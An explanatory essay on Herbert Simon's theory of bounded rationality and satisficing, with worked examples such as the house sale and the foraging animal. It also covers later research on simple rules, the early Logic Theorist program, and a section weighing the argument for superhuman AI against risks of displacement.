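# Simon's bounded rationality and the ambition to build machines without its limits

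## Bounded rationality, unbounded rationality and the argument for superhuman AI

Bounded rationality is purposeful choice by an agent with limited knowledge, limited computing capacity and limited time. The American social scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) introduced the term in 1957 for an idea he had worked on since the 1940s. He argued that people cannot choose in the way economic theory then assumed, because nobody knows enough, or can calculate enough, to find the best option every time. Simon received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 1978 and was also one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

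If the limits Simon described are specific to brains, perhaps a machine could be built without them. Some writers go further and argue that machines with looser limits would improve themselves until they surpassed people at nearly all intellectual work. Critics reply that people might then lose their jobs, their influence over events or their lives, and that enthusiasts have not taken these risks seriously enough.

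### The fully rational chooser

Economists have long worked with an imaginary person called economic man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as someone who knows all his options, foresees what each would lead to, and can do any mathematics needed to find the best one.

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), took models of this kind apart into their components. There is a set A of alternatives open to the chooser, and a set S of outcomes that might follow. A function V puts a number on each outcome according to how much the chooser values it. For every alternative a, a probability Pₐ(s) gives the chance that outcome s will occur if the chooser picks a. The usual rule is to work out, for each alternative,

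expected value of a = the sum, over all outcomes s, of Pₐ(s) × V(s)

and then to take the alternative with the highest total. Philosophers and economists generally call the numbers utilities and the total expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker would most like to be dry with free hands and least like to be wet.

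| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free hands: 10 | 4 |

Taking the umbrella gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it.

If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the walker still ranks them in the same order. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. To apply the rule, a chooser therefore has to know how much she prefers one outcome to another, not just which she prefers. Someone without probabilities can use another classical rule in Simon's list, which is to pick the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad. Under both sets of numbers, that means taking the umbrella.

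The best-known argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It applies to a person who can rank any two gambles, ranks them consistently, considers no gamble infinitely better than another, and keeps the same preference between two gambles when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. The theorem shows that outcomes can be assigned utilities such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. She doesn't need to do any arithmetic to have such preferences, but the theorem doesn't provide a method for forming them.

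### What the calculation requires

The umbrella problem is easy because someone has already done the hard part by writing down two acts, two kinds of weather and a number for everything. Simon's complaint was about that part. To follow the rule, a chooser would have to specify each possible outcome exactly, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. She would have to compare any two outcomes, however unlike, and decide which was better or that they were equally good. She would also need a definite probability for each. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon added that she would need to be certain how she will value things in the future. In life she also has to look for her alternatives, because nobody gives her a list.

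The number of calculations also grows fast. One uncertain yes-or-no matter, such as whether it rains, gives two possible states of the world, but thirty independent ones give more than a billion, and the chooser has to consider every state for every act. Even in chess, which involves no chance, a player who applied game theory's exact method would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, according to an example of Simon's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats.

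Leonard Savage, a statistician who did much to build the modern theory, raised an odder case in 1967, in which a person must bet on a remote digit of π. Mathematics already determines the digit, so a perfectly consistent chooser cannot treat it as uncertain. She has to compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the effort that thinking takes. He suspected but could not prove that the attempt would end in paradox.

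Economists had a defence that did not depend on anyone performing such calculations. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory is acceptable if its predictions are good enough for the purpose, however unrealistic its assumptions. Simon replied that the successful predictions did not require perfect rationality. For instance, people generally buy less of a good when its price rises. Gary Becker, an economist friendly to the classical theory, had shown that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, lead to the same pattern because a change in prices changes what people can afford. Simon had written in 1955 that he knew of no evidence that people perform these computations, or could, in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind.

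### Two questions about limits

Unbounded rationality is choice of the best option by an agent with no limit on computation. Simon called the human version "global" rationality. Falling short of it is different from being irrational, although Becker used "irrational" for any departure from maximising utility. A boundedly rational person has goals and pursues them with the means available. She may, for example, satisfice, which is Simon's term for searching only until an option meets a set standard. Limited computing power is only one of her constraints. The literature survey in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) gives the economist Roy Radner's list, which also includes observation, memory, communication and delay.

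In computing, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure explicit enough for a machine to carry out. A heuristic is a rule that cuts down search without guaranteeing the best answer. A house-hunter who looks only at streets near a railway station is using a heuristic, and may miss the best house in town. The terms overlap, since a programmer can write a heuristic as an algorithm.

Machines have limits too. Simon's Nobel lecture refers to the "limited computational powers of men and computers". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies bounded rationality to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Such an agent has to decide which tool to use, when to call in a human supervisor and when to stop, and each of these is a decision about how to use limited resources.

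In 1955, Simon separated two questions about organisms with limited capabilities. The first is how such an organism should behave rationally, given its limits. The second is how its capabilities could grow, so that its actions would be more rational when "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model". He did not think the two questions were opposed. He pointed out that to compare two limited procedures, people usually need a broader standard of rationality that covers both.

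The theory of bounded rationality grew out of the question of how to act well within limits. More than one way to reduce those limits has been proposed, and Simon himself suggested organisation. His Nobel lecture presents firms and governments as machinery for coping with how little one person can understand and compute, because they divide a problem among specialists. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi extend this idea to markets and democracy.

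Another answer is to build a better calculator, which Simon touched on at the end of the 1955 paper. He guessed that if a person and a computer both took a comprehensive intelligence test, each would look like a genius on the parts where the other looked like a moron. Studying different definitions of rationality might suggest how to design machines that scored reasonably well on their weak parts. He did not expect computing power alone to be enough, since he also hoped that his simpler definitions would help with problems far beyond any computer then expected. Still, the ambition to build machines without human limits is an attempt to build a better calculator.

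### The argument in four steps

Superhuman AI, which many writers call "superintelligence", is AI that outperforms the best people at practically all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, with each gain making the next one faster or larger. The singularity is the point at which such a process changes human affairs in ways that can't be predicted. Writers use the last two terms loosely. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), treats them as the same thing, while *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of the idea, cites a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity.

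With those terms, the argument from Simon's limits to superhuman AI goes as follows:

1. The limits on human rationality are facts about brains.
2. Machines need not share them.
3. Machines that went beyond those limits would improve themselves into superhuman AI.
4. This is worth bringing about.

The claim about brains has a basis in Simon's work. He wrote in 1955 that some of the limits a chooser must take as given may lie within the skin of the organism, such as how fast it can move or how much it can compute. On this view, the speed of human thought is an accident of biology and not part of what it means to choose well. Simon also identified a difficulty outside the organism, the uncertainty of the world itself, which the claim about brains does not cover.

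Many AI researchers hope that machines might escape the brain's limits. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the field as an attempt to construct a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfect chooser imagined by economists. Das (2022), in *Rationality in current era*, surveyed five years of research and found that some authors expect bounded rationality to persist whatever happens in computing, some expect AI mainly to help people understand it, and others expect AI to push the bounds outward. One author in the survey argues that people, though bounded themselves, do not pass their limitations on to the machines they make, but Das remarks that this author attempts no rigorous proof. The same author holds that technology can stretch the bounds of rationality but never make it perfect.

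The argument for superhuman AI requires only that machines have looser limits than people, not that they have no limits. A program that could weigh a million times as many options as a person would still be boundedly rational in Simon's sense and have to leave most chess positions unexamined.

Advocates base their case for self-improvement on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965 and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularized. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines.

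The claim that all this is worth bringing about is a value judgement. The essay *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026) finds the spirit of that claim in two phrases from the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and "intelligence too cheap to meter". Thinking has been scarce because minds are bounded, and AGI would make it abundant. The essay adds that this abundance could complement people's own thinking or substitute for it.

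### Displacement from work, from control and from existence

A person can believe that superhuman AI is possible, even likely, and want nobody to build it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, took a similar position in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In the accompanying announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, executive director Anthony Aguirre said that companies were racing toward AI "designed to replace people" and that nobody building it had asked humanity whether this was acceptable.

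The objection to the four-step argument is that its advocates give too little weight to displacement when they call superhuman AI worth bringing about. Displacement means people losing their paid work, their control over events, or their lives because machines take their place. The Statement on Superintelligence mentions all three, as economic obsolescence, disempowerment and extinction. They need separate treatment because evidence about one may be of little use in judging another, as when the number of layoffs doesn't help estimate the chance of extinction.

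Displacement from work happens when employers no longer want a person's labour at a wage the person can live on. It varies in degree and reaches some occupations before others, and a government can soften it with money.

Displacement from control happens when events stop depending on what people decide. It can happen to someone with a secure job. An official who approves whatever a program recommends, because nobody in the office can check it, has lost control but still draws a salary. The opposite is also conceivable, since voters who had lost their jobs to machines and lived on public payments might still decide what the machines were allowed to do.

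Displacement from existence means death and, in the extreme case, human extinction. It could happen before mass unemployment, while most people still have jobs. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas a society can in principle reverse a bad labour policy and may be able to take back power it has handed over.

The expected-value model helps clarify what "too little weight" could mean. In this model, an outcome's weight is its probability multiplied by its value. An advocate might therefore underrate extinction by thinking it less likely than the evidence warrants, or underrate unemployment by treating it as a minor harm. An outcome the advocate never considered gets no weight, however bad it would be. But an advocate who has considered a loss, estimated it fairly and accepted it for the sake of something better has not neglected it, though the people who would bear the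 loss may still object.

Their objection involves a comparison that the model leaves out. Most decision theorists now understand utilities as measuring one person's preferences, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is no clear way to compare a utility of 10 for Alice with a utility of 10 for Bob. If superhuman AI cured one person's disease and took away another's livelihood, somebody would have to decide how to compare the gain with the loss, because the rule of maximising expected utility does not provide a way to do so.

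## Simon's model of choice with limited knowledge and computation, 1947 to 1956

Simon's theory grew out of a budget dispute over playgrounds. In 1934 and 1935 he studied public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the programme was for, but they kept quarrelling over how much money should go to maintaining the grounds and how much to supervising children's play. The textbook economic rule was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture that the two officials couldn't apply this rule because nobody knew how much good a dollar did in either use. The public works official saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation official saw it as a place where children played with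 adult guidance.

People who can't tell which actions serve an organisation's overall goal judge them by a smaller goal whose achievement they can observe. Simon called this subgoal identification. He and a colleague, Dearborn, later found it among executives who had all read the same description of a company in difficulty. Those from sales and accounting thought the company had a sales problem, while those from manufacturing thought the trouble lay in its internal organisation.

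*Administrative Behavior* (1947), the book version of Simon's dissertation, attributed people's failure to be perfectly rational in organisations to limits of knowledge and calculation. By 1978, Simon thought the book had described bounded rationality mostly in terms of what such rationality lacks. The book did not give an exact account of how people choose despite these limits, and Simon took the first steps towards one in papers published in 1955 and 1956.

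### Looking for an option that is good enough

Simon's 1955 model has the same components as the classical one but requires less of the chooser for each one. For example, she considers only some of the alternatives available to her. Simon represented these as a subset of the full set A, because an option that never occurs to her can't affect her choice.

Next he simplified the values. Instead of putting a separate number on every outcome, the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory ones, with a pay-off of 1, and unsatisfactory ones, with a pay-off of 0. Someone selling a house might count any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Prices of $16,000 and $25,000 would then both score 1, though any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon had two answers to this objection. Offers often come one at a time, so the seller may never have both to choose from. And if extra money matters less and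 less to her beyond a certain point, a single step from 0 to 1 can be a fair approximation of her preferences.

With pay-offs this simple, a chooser can follow a two-part search rule:

1. Find a set of outcomes, S′, that are all satisfactory.
2. Find an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie in S′.

Suppose the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella will settle for staying dry. Taking it can only lead to being dry, so that option passes. Leaving it at home might lead to being wet, so that option fails. She can decide without assigning utilities to the outcomes or estimating the chance of rain. But if she insists on staying dry with her hands free, neither option passes, and the rule doesn't tell her which to choose. The rule is also very cautious. If she settles for staying dry, she must carry the umbrella even when the chance of rain is one in a million.

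In a 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Simon listed variants that avoid this excessive caution. In one, the chooser accepts any alternative whose expected value reaches a set figure. In another, the chooser accepts any alternative with a small enough chance of falling below that figure. Both again require the chooser to know probabilities, and neither is in the published paper.

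The rule saves effort mainly by reducing the information a chooser needs. She usually starts with only a vague idea of which outcomes her actions would lead to. To optimise, she would have to refine all of it, but to follow Simon's rule she needs to refine only the part that concerns outcomes she would accept. Simon thought chess players worked this way in the middle of a game. A player has a rough idea of some clearly won positions, perhaps ten moves ahead. She picks a move that might lead to one of them and checks the opponent's replies. If any reply would spoil the plan, she tries another move.

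Simon tried his procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal lines of play, which corresponds to a little over thirty choices at every move. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position. Two positions are a small sample, and he called the estimate rough. The reduction also depends on players being able to recognise many won positions long before checkmate. If nobody could tell who was winning until the last move, a player would have no earlier point at which to stop searching. Simon was soon helping to write chess programs that searched selectively.

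Simon found a parallel in linear programming, a method for planning under constraints. A planner preparing a country for war may first check whether a plan is feasible, meaning that it uses no more workers and steel than the country has. Finding the best feasible plan is a further task. If the planner also requires the pay-off to exceed some minimum, that adds one more inequality to check, and any feasible plan that meets it will do.

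### Several goals without a common scale

A person comparing two jobs by expected utility would have to decide how much salary makes up for a worse climate or a less pleasant office. In Simon's model, she judges each on its own scale. Each outcome has several pay-offs, V₁, V₂ and so on, and each kind of pay-off has its own minimum, k₁, k₂ and so on. An outcome is satisfactory if Vᵢ is at least kᵢ for every i.

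Simon used the same device for group decisions, where each item on the list is one member's pay-off and a satisfactory outcome is one that every member can accept. He also used it for actions that might turn out in several ways with unknown odds. The chooser can treat each possible result as an item on the list and accept the action only if every result meets a minimum.

Setting a separate minimum for each feature of a job gives no way to rank two jobs that both pass, and it rules out a job that just misses one minimum but is superb in every other respect. Still, people sometimes seem to choose this way. *Satisficing* (2022), a review by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs of more than sixty years of research on the subject, describes an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they chose among familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate standard for each attribute predicted their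 behaviour much better than a model based on expected utility. Once they had found a packet that met all their standards, they checked it over and stopped looking.

### Standards that rise and fall

How the standard is set matters, because a chooser may find nothing if it is too high and will accept almost anything if it is too low. Simon borrowed from psychology the idea of the *Anspruchsniveau*, which Tamara Dembo had written about in 1931 and Kurt Lewin brought into English as "level of aspiration". A person's aspiration level changes with experience, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce.

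Adjusting the aspiration level fills two gaps in the search rule. If no option is satisfactory, the level falls until one is, and if too many are, it rises until few are left. The chooser can also respond to failure by considering more alternatives. Simon described organisms that mostly do this as more persistent than those that mostly lower their standards. He had noticed the habit when he gave students and friends a puzzle about running a hot-dog stand. One option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they could not compute. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he allowed and kept trying to invent safer ones.

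Simon admitted that the principle was vague. If an aspiration level can move by any amount at any time, an observer can call every choice satisfactory after the fact, and the theory predicts nothing. It also can't predict which of several satisfactory options a person will take unless it specifies the order in which she looks at them. A usable version has to specify when the level changes and by how much. Artinger and colleagues give one in which the chooser sets a level and accepts the first option that reaches it. If none has done so after a fixed period, she changes the level by a fixed amount and keeps looking.

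A study of the news magazine industry, described in the same review, provides some evidence of what moves the level. Blettner and co-authors found that publishers set their targets mainly by their own past results, but began to look at how competitors were doing when they came close to bankruptcy.

### The house sale

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon asked how someone selling a house could set the best possible standard for accepting an offer. (His Nobel lecture mistakenly places the example in the 1956 paper.) Each day the seller sets an acceptance price, takes the highest offer if it exceeds that price, and otherwise waits. Simon solved the problem in general symbols. As a numerical example, suppose one offer arrives each day for five days, and each is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000, regardless of earlier offers. The seller can't go back to an offer she has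 refused, and she must take the fifth if she gets that far.

The way to solve this is to start at the end. A seller who reaches the fifth day gets $15,000 on average. On the fourth day she should therefore accept anything above $15,000 and refuse anything below it. Half of all offers clear that price, and those that do average $17,500, so a seller who reaches the fourth day can expect

½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250.

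She gives that up by selling on the third day, so it becomes her acceptance price for that day. Repeating this step gives her remaining acceptance prices.

| Day | Accept offers above | Chance of such an offer | Average of such offers | Expected price on reaching this day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | any offer | 1 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | 0.500 | $17,500 | $16,250 |
| 3 | $16,250 | 0.375 | $18,125 | $16,953 |
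| 2 | $16,953 | 0.305 | $18,477 | $17,417 |
| 1 | $17,417 | 0.258 | $18,709 | $17,751 |

The table shows Simon's general result that, on any day, the best acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to earn if she refuses and then follows the best policy. A seller who follows this policy from the first day earns $17,751 on average.

Now take a seller who decides that $16,000 is good enough and sticks to it until the last day. Each offer has a 0.4 chance of reaching her standard, and those that do average $18,000. The chance that all of the first four fall short is 0.6⁴, or 0.1296, and in that case she takes the fifth offer for an average of $15,000. Her expected price is

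0.8704 × $18,000 + 0.1296 × $15,000 = $17,611,

which is $140 less than the optimum, or under one per cent. A seller who holds out for $19,500 does much worse. Only one offer in twenty reaches that figure, so she has a 0.8145 chance of still owning the house on the fifth day, and she averages 0.1855 × $19,750 + 0.8145 × $15,000 = $15,881.

The standard doesn't have to be exact. Any fixed figure between about $14,800 and $18,100 gives an average within $500 of the optimum. Adjusting the standard also helps a seller who starts with a bad one. If the seller who wanted $19,500 lowers her price by $1,000 a day, her average rises to $17,289, which recovers three-quarters of what she would have lost by holding out for $19,500.

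To sell the house optimally, the seller in Simon's example had to know how many offers would come and the probability of every price on every remaining day. Simon called this "virtually complete information" about future offers. The calculation takes a few minutes with a pencil, so a faster computer would be little use to a seller who lacks the information. A machine built to escape human limits by calculating better would face the same ignorance about buyers.

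The optimiser can lose her advantage if she has the facts wrong. If offers really run from $8,000 to $18,000 and she keeps to the acceptance prices in the table, she averages $15,055, while the seller with a fixed standard of $16,000 averages $15,362. If offers run from $12,000 to $22,000 instead, the optimiser, still using those prices, averages $19,366 and the other seller $18,949.

Simon proposed "a more bumbling kind of rationality" for a seller who lacks the information. Without calculating any probabilities, she starts with a rather high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts her price up or down until somebody makes an offer she accepts.

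### An animal that looks three moves ahead

Simon's 1955 paper described the chooser, and its 1956 sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", turned to the chooser's environment. In the sequel, Simon imagined an animal with very simple needs and introduced the word "satisfice". The biologist Nigel Franks retells the model in his 1994 essay *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*, where he calls Simon one of the first behavioural ecologists.

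The animal lives on a network of paths. It only ever rests, explores or eats. Food lies at a few of the points where paths meet, scattered at random, and the animal wanders at random until it sees some, then goes straight there and eats. Whether it lives to the next meal depends on four numbers:

- p, the share of points that have food
- d, the number of paths leading on from each point
- v, how many moves ahead the animal can see
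- H, how many moves it can make between meals without starving

After each move, dᵛ new points come into view. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power dᵛ. The animal must see food within H − v moves, because it needs the last v moves to walk there. Its chance of survival from one meal to the next is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ).

Simon took p = 1/10,000, d = 10, v = 3 and H − v = 100. Each move then reveals 1,000 new points, and the chance that at least one has food is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.095. The chance of seeing no food in 100 moves is about 0.000045, so the animal starves roughly once in 22,000 searches. Franks gives the rounder figure of one in 10,000.

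If the animal's reserves last for 133 moves instead of 100, its risk of starving falls below one in 100,000. If they still last for 100 moves but the animal can see four moves ahead instead of three, the risk falls below one in 10⁴⁰, because each extra move of vision multiplies the number of points in view by ten. A blind animal that had to stumble on its food would have about a one per cent chance of finding any in 100 moves.

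This creature does very well with no map, no probabilities and no way of comparing one meal with another, largely because of its surroundings. Whether a simple rule is good enough depends on where the animal uses it. If food were ten times as rare, the same animal with the same eyesight would starve before its next meal more than one time in three.

Simon also wrote a short story on this theme, which the blog Club Troppo posted in 2020 under the title *A short story by Herbert Simon*. A man named Hugo lives in a maze of rooms joined by glass doors. When he is hungry, he looks through each of the room's four or five exits and can see five or six doors ahead. If he sees a dining table, he walks to it. Otherwise he moves to another room and looks again.

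In 1986 the biologists Stephens and Krebs objected to the idea that animals settle for what is good enough. They argued that animals compete, so over many generations efficient foragers should replace those that merely get by. Franks accepts this but thinks Simon's larger point still holds, because the environment limits how good any decision can be. He expects complex surroundings to constrain teams of robots as they constrain ants.

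In Simon's model, sharper senses use no extra energy, so sharper is always better. *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* (2022) instead makes an animal's metabolic rate depend on how far it can detect food. In simulations of a 100-gram forager with food every 25 or 50 metres along a line, average lifetime peaked at a certain detection range and fell beyond it. Natural selection might produce this best range even though no individual animal could work it out. Computer scientists after Simon asked a similar question about programs, under the name bounded optimality.

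The animal's environment is also simple in other ways, and the social scientist Fred Emery, whose 1967 classification Franks describes, put it in the simplest of four classes. Nothing in it changes, no rival wants the same food, and the food follows no pattern the animal could learn. In Emery's hardest class, which includes the environments of fishing fleets and companies, the surroundings change on their own while other players react.

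### How to decide and what to decide

By the 1970s Simon had names for two ways of judging a choice. A choice is substantively rational if it is the right one for the chooser's goals in her circumstances. It is procedurally rational if she reached it by a sensible process, given what she knew and could compute. Accepting $16,500 on the first day of the house sale is not substantively rational, because waiting is worth $17,417. But it may be procedurally rational for a seller who has no idea what buyers will offer tomorrow.

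The difference matters for predicting behaviour. An economist who assumes substantive rationality can deduce what people will do from their goals and situation alone. If people follow procedures, the economist has to study which ones they use. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon argued that two firms in identical circumstances may act differently because they decide differently, and that economists' forecasts for whole markets depend on their assumptions about how firms decide.

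He also described how a planner can settle for less than the true optimum, either by simplifying the problem until it has an exact solution or by keeping it realistic and looking for a solution that is good enough. Simon and three colleagues took the first approach with a company that wanted to keep production and employment steady while orders went up and down. They assumed that costs rose with the square of any deviation, which turned a very heavy calculation into a simple linear rule. It also meant that managers needed only the average forecast of sales and could ignore the rest of the probability distribution. The optimal rule for this simplified model was at best satisfactory for the company. Simon found it somewhat ironic that one of the colleagues, John Muth, went on to use this special case as a foundation for rational expectations, the theory that people forecast as well as the best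 economic model does.

In the lecture, Simon expected the boundary to move as computers grew more powerful and new methods changed both what experts advised and what firms did. Formal methods for deciding when to reorder stock had already reduced American companies' inventories. Better computing would loosen one of the limits in his theory, but it would not tell a company what its customers would order.

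Simon was confident in the evidence about individuals. Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and a study of who buys flood insurance, had shown that people do not even behave as if they maximised expected utility. He was more careful about organisations. He said that case studies of their decisions almost all agreed with his kind of model, but that researchers did not yet know how to use them for a formal test.

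### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs?

Economists could easily treat satisficing as optimising that takes the cost of search into account. Looking for options takes time and money, so a rational person stops when another look would cost more than it is likely to bring in. George Stigler built a theory of search on this principle in 1961, using the purchase of a second-hand car as his example.

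The house sale shows that satisficing can be the best policy. Suppose offers keep coming without a deadline, still between $10,000 and $20,000, and each day of waiting costs the seller $800. If she has an offer of $16,000, there is a 0.4 chance that tomorrow's will be higher, and if it is, it will be higher by $2,000 on average. Waiting another day therefore gains her an average of 0.4 × $2,000 = $800, which equals the cost. Her best policy is to take the first offer of $16,000 or more, as a satisficer with that standard would. If waiting costs only $200 a day, the best standard is $18,000.

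This result is general. Artinger and colleagues report that in many search problems the optimal policy takes the form of an aspiration level. A famous example is the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates one at a time in random order, can't call anyone back, and wants to hire the best. With a long list of candidates, the employer should reject the first 37 per cent and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them.

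Simon had anticipated the objection in 1955, when he agreed that if pay-offs and the cost of finding alternatives were both measurable in money, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But he replied that the chooser usually does not know these costs and has no weights for comparing her different goals. In his Nobel lecture he added that Stigler's version makes her problem harder, because she must work out both the best option and what it is worth to work it out more accurately. The economist John Conlisk later pointed out that if thinking takes time and effort, so does deciding how much to think, and so does deciding how much to think about that. Savage's bet on a digit of π had raised the same difficulty.

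The reply is strong against anyone who claims that people perform the calculation. Stigler's defenders can still take Friedman's position that people only behave as if they had performed it. But in the endless house sale, every standard between $15,000 and $20,000 is optimal for some daily cost, from $1,250 down to nothing. An economist who sees a seller accept $16,000 can always conclude that waiting must have cost her $800 a day. Unless somebody measures that cost separately, the claim rules out very little.

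Watching how people decide is a better test, and Artinger and Gigerenzer did this for Stigler's own example, the used-car market. They studied how dealers set prices online under great uncertainty. A standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices well, but it did not predict what dealers did with a particular car. Nearly all of them set a high starting price, held it for a fixed time, cut it, usually by a set amount, and repeated this until the car sold, much like Simon's house-seller. This habit explains why one dealer may offer two almost identical cars at different prices, since the cheaper one has been on sale longer.

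The study also gives the optimisers some support. Dealers in densely populated areas, with more competition nearby, waited less time before cutting a price, and in such places a dealer does learn sooner that a price is too high. The procedure seems to have adapted to local conditions. Simon had allowed for this, saying that in a long-run equilibrium, choosing by an aspiration level that adapts might even be equivalent to choosing optimally with search costs included. The two sides disagree about what happens before people reach such an equilibrium, or when conditions change too quickly for them ever to reach it.

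### When satisficing does well

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent much of his career arguing that simple rules can beat elaborate ones. He, Artinger and their colleagues argue that whether they do depends on the kind of problem. Under risk, the chooser knows all the options, all the outcomes and their probabilities, as in the house sale with known offers. An optimal policy then exists, and satisficing can at best match it.

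Some fully specified problems are too big to solve. Gabaix and co-authors gave people a small search problem, with three goods of one attribute each, for which economists know the optimal method. They also gave participants a larger problem, with eight goods and nine attributes, for which the optimal method was too much to compute. A rule of looking only one step ahead worked for both problems and described what the participants did. The review also mentions the problem of finding the shortest tour of 50 cities, which has more than 10⁶² possible routes. That example makes the case for simple rules look stronger than it is. A huge number of options does not prove that the best one is out of reach, since exact methods that avoid checking every route have long since solved tours of thousands of cities.

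Under uncertainty, as the review defines it, nobody can list everything that might happen. Here Artinger and colleagues think satisficing can come out ahead, and they explain why with a formula from statistics. Suppose somebody uses past data to build a forecasting rule. Its average squared error on new cases is

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that comes from a rule having the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the rule to one sample, when another sample would have produced different forecasts. A rule with many adjustable parts can have low bias and high variance. A simple rule may be somewhat wrong every time and still have a smaller total error, because it has few parts to fit.

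Many retailers predict that a customer will buy again if she has bought something within a set number of days, and otherwise assume she won't. Wübben and von Wangenheim set out to show that a sophisticated statistical model would do better than this rule of thumb, but found that the rule did as well or better in data from three industries. Artinger and co-authors later compared a similar rule with logistic regression and machine learning on 60 data sets, and the rule was the best single method. Such a rule does well where one clue, such as how recently the customer bought, outweighs all the others together.

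Uncertainty can also make an apparent mistake look sensible. Some taxi drivers stop work once they have earned a set amount, so they go home early on the days when business is best. That would be foolish if drivers could tell in advance which hours would pay well. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs found that drivers could hardly predict their hourly earnings, and that most stopped after working a fixed number of hours or earning a fixed amount.

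Gigerenzer and his co-authors ran many of the comparisons that their review relies on. The rules they tested also differ in kind. One, called take-the-best, compares two options on one attribute at a time and decides by the first attribute on which they differ, so its "aspiration level" is any difference greater than zero. Its success is stronger evidence for simple forecasting rules in general than for Simon's search through alternatives.

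Şimşek and Buckmann tested simple rules on 63 data sets. The rules were effective when there was little data to learn from, but their lead disappeared as the sample grew, a limit that matters for machines. A company with millions of purchase records therefore has much less reason to use a rule of thumb than a shop with a few hundred customers, which may do best with one.

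## Simon's thinking machines and what became of his predictions, 1956 to 2026

In the mid-1950s Simon began to put his theory of choice into computer programs with Allen Newell, who had left graduate study in mathematics at Princeton to work at RAND, and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Newell and Shaw had used a calculating machine to print imitation radar maps for an air-defence exercise, which taught all three men that a machine built for arithmetic could handle other symbols too. Newell wanted to start with chess, but the computers of the day had too little memory. They chose logic instead, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms.

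### The Logic Theorist

Their program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs. Simon stepped through the procedure by hand on 15 December 1955, and on 9 August 1956 the program produced its first proof, of *Principia*'s theorem 2.01. With → for "implies" and ¬ for "not", the theorem is

(p → ¬p) → ¬p

or in words, a statement that implies its own negation is false.

A machine can search for a proof by deriving everything that follows from the axioms until it reaches the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually type every book in the museum. They rejected it because the number of derived statements grows far too fast. Newell and Simon's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956) describes a program that used heuristics like those people use. It started from the theorem and worked backwards, looking for known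 statements from which the theorem would follow.

Its simplest method was substitution. The program searched its axioms and earlier theorems for one with a similar shape to the target, then tried to make the two identical by replacing letters or rewriting a connective. For theorem 2.01 the right starting point is the axiom (A ∨ A) → A, where ∨ means "or". Putting ¬p in place of A gives

(¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p.

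*Principia* defines x → y as ¬x ∨ y, so the part in brackets is another way of writing p → ¬p. Replacing it with p → ¬p gives the theorem.

When substitution failed, the program created a subproblem. To prove B, it could look for a known theorem of the form A → B and then try to prove A. To prove A → C, it could look for a known theorem A → B and then try to prove B → C. It added each subproblem to a list, and each could produce subproblems of its own.

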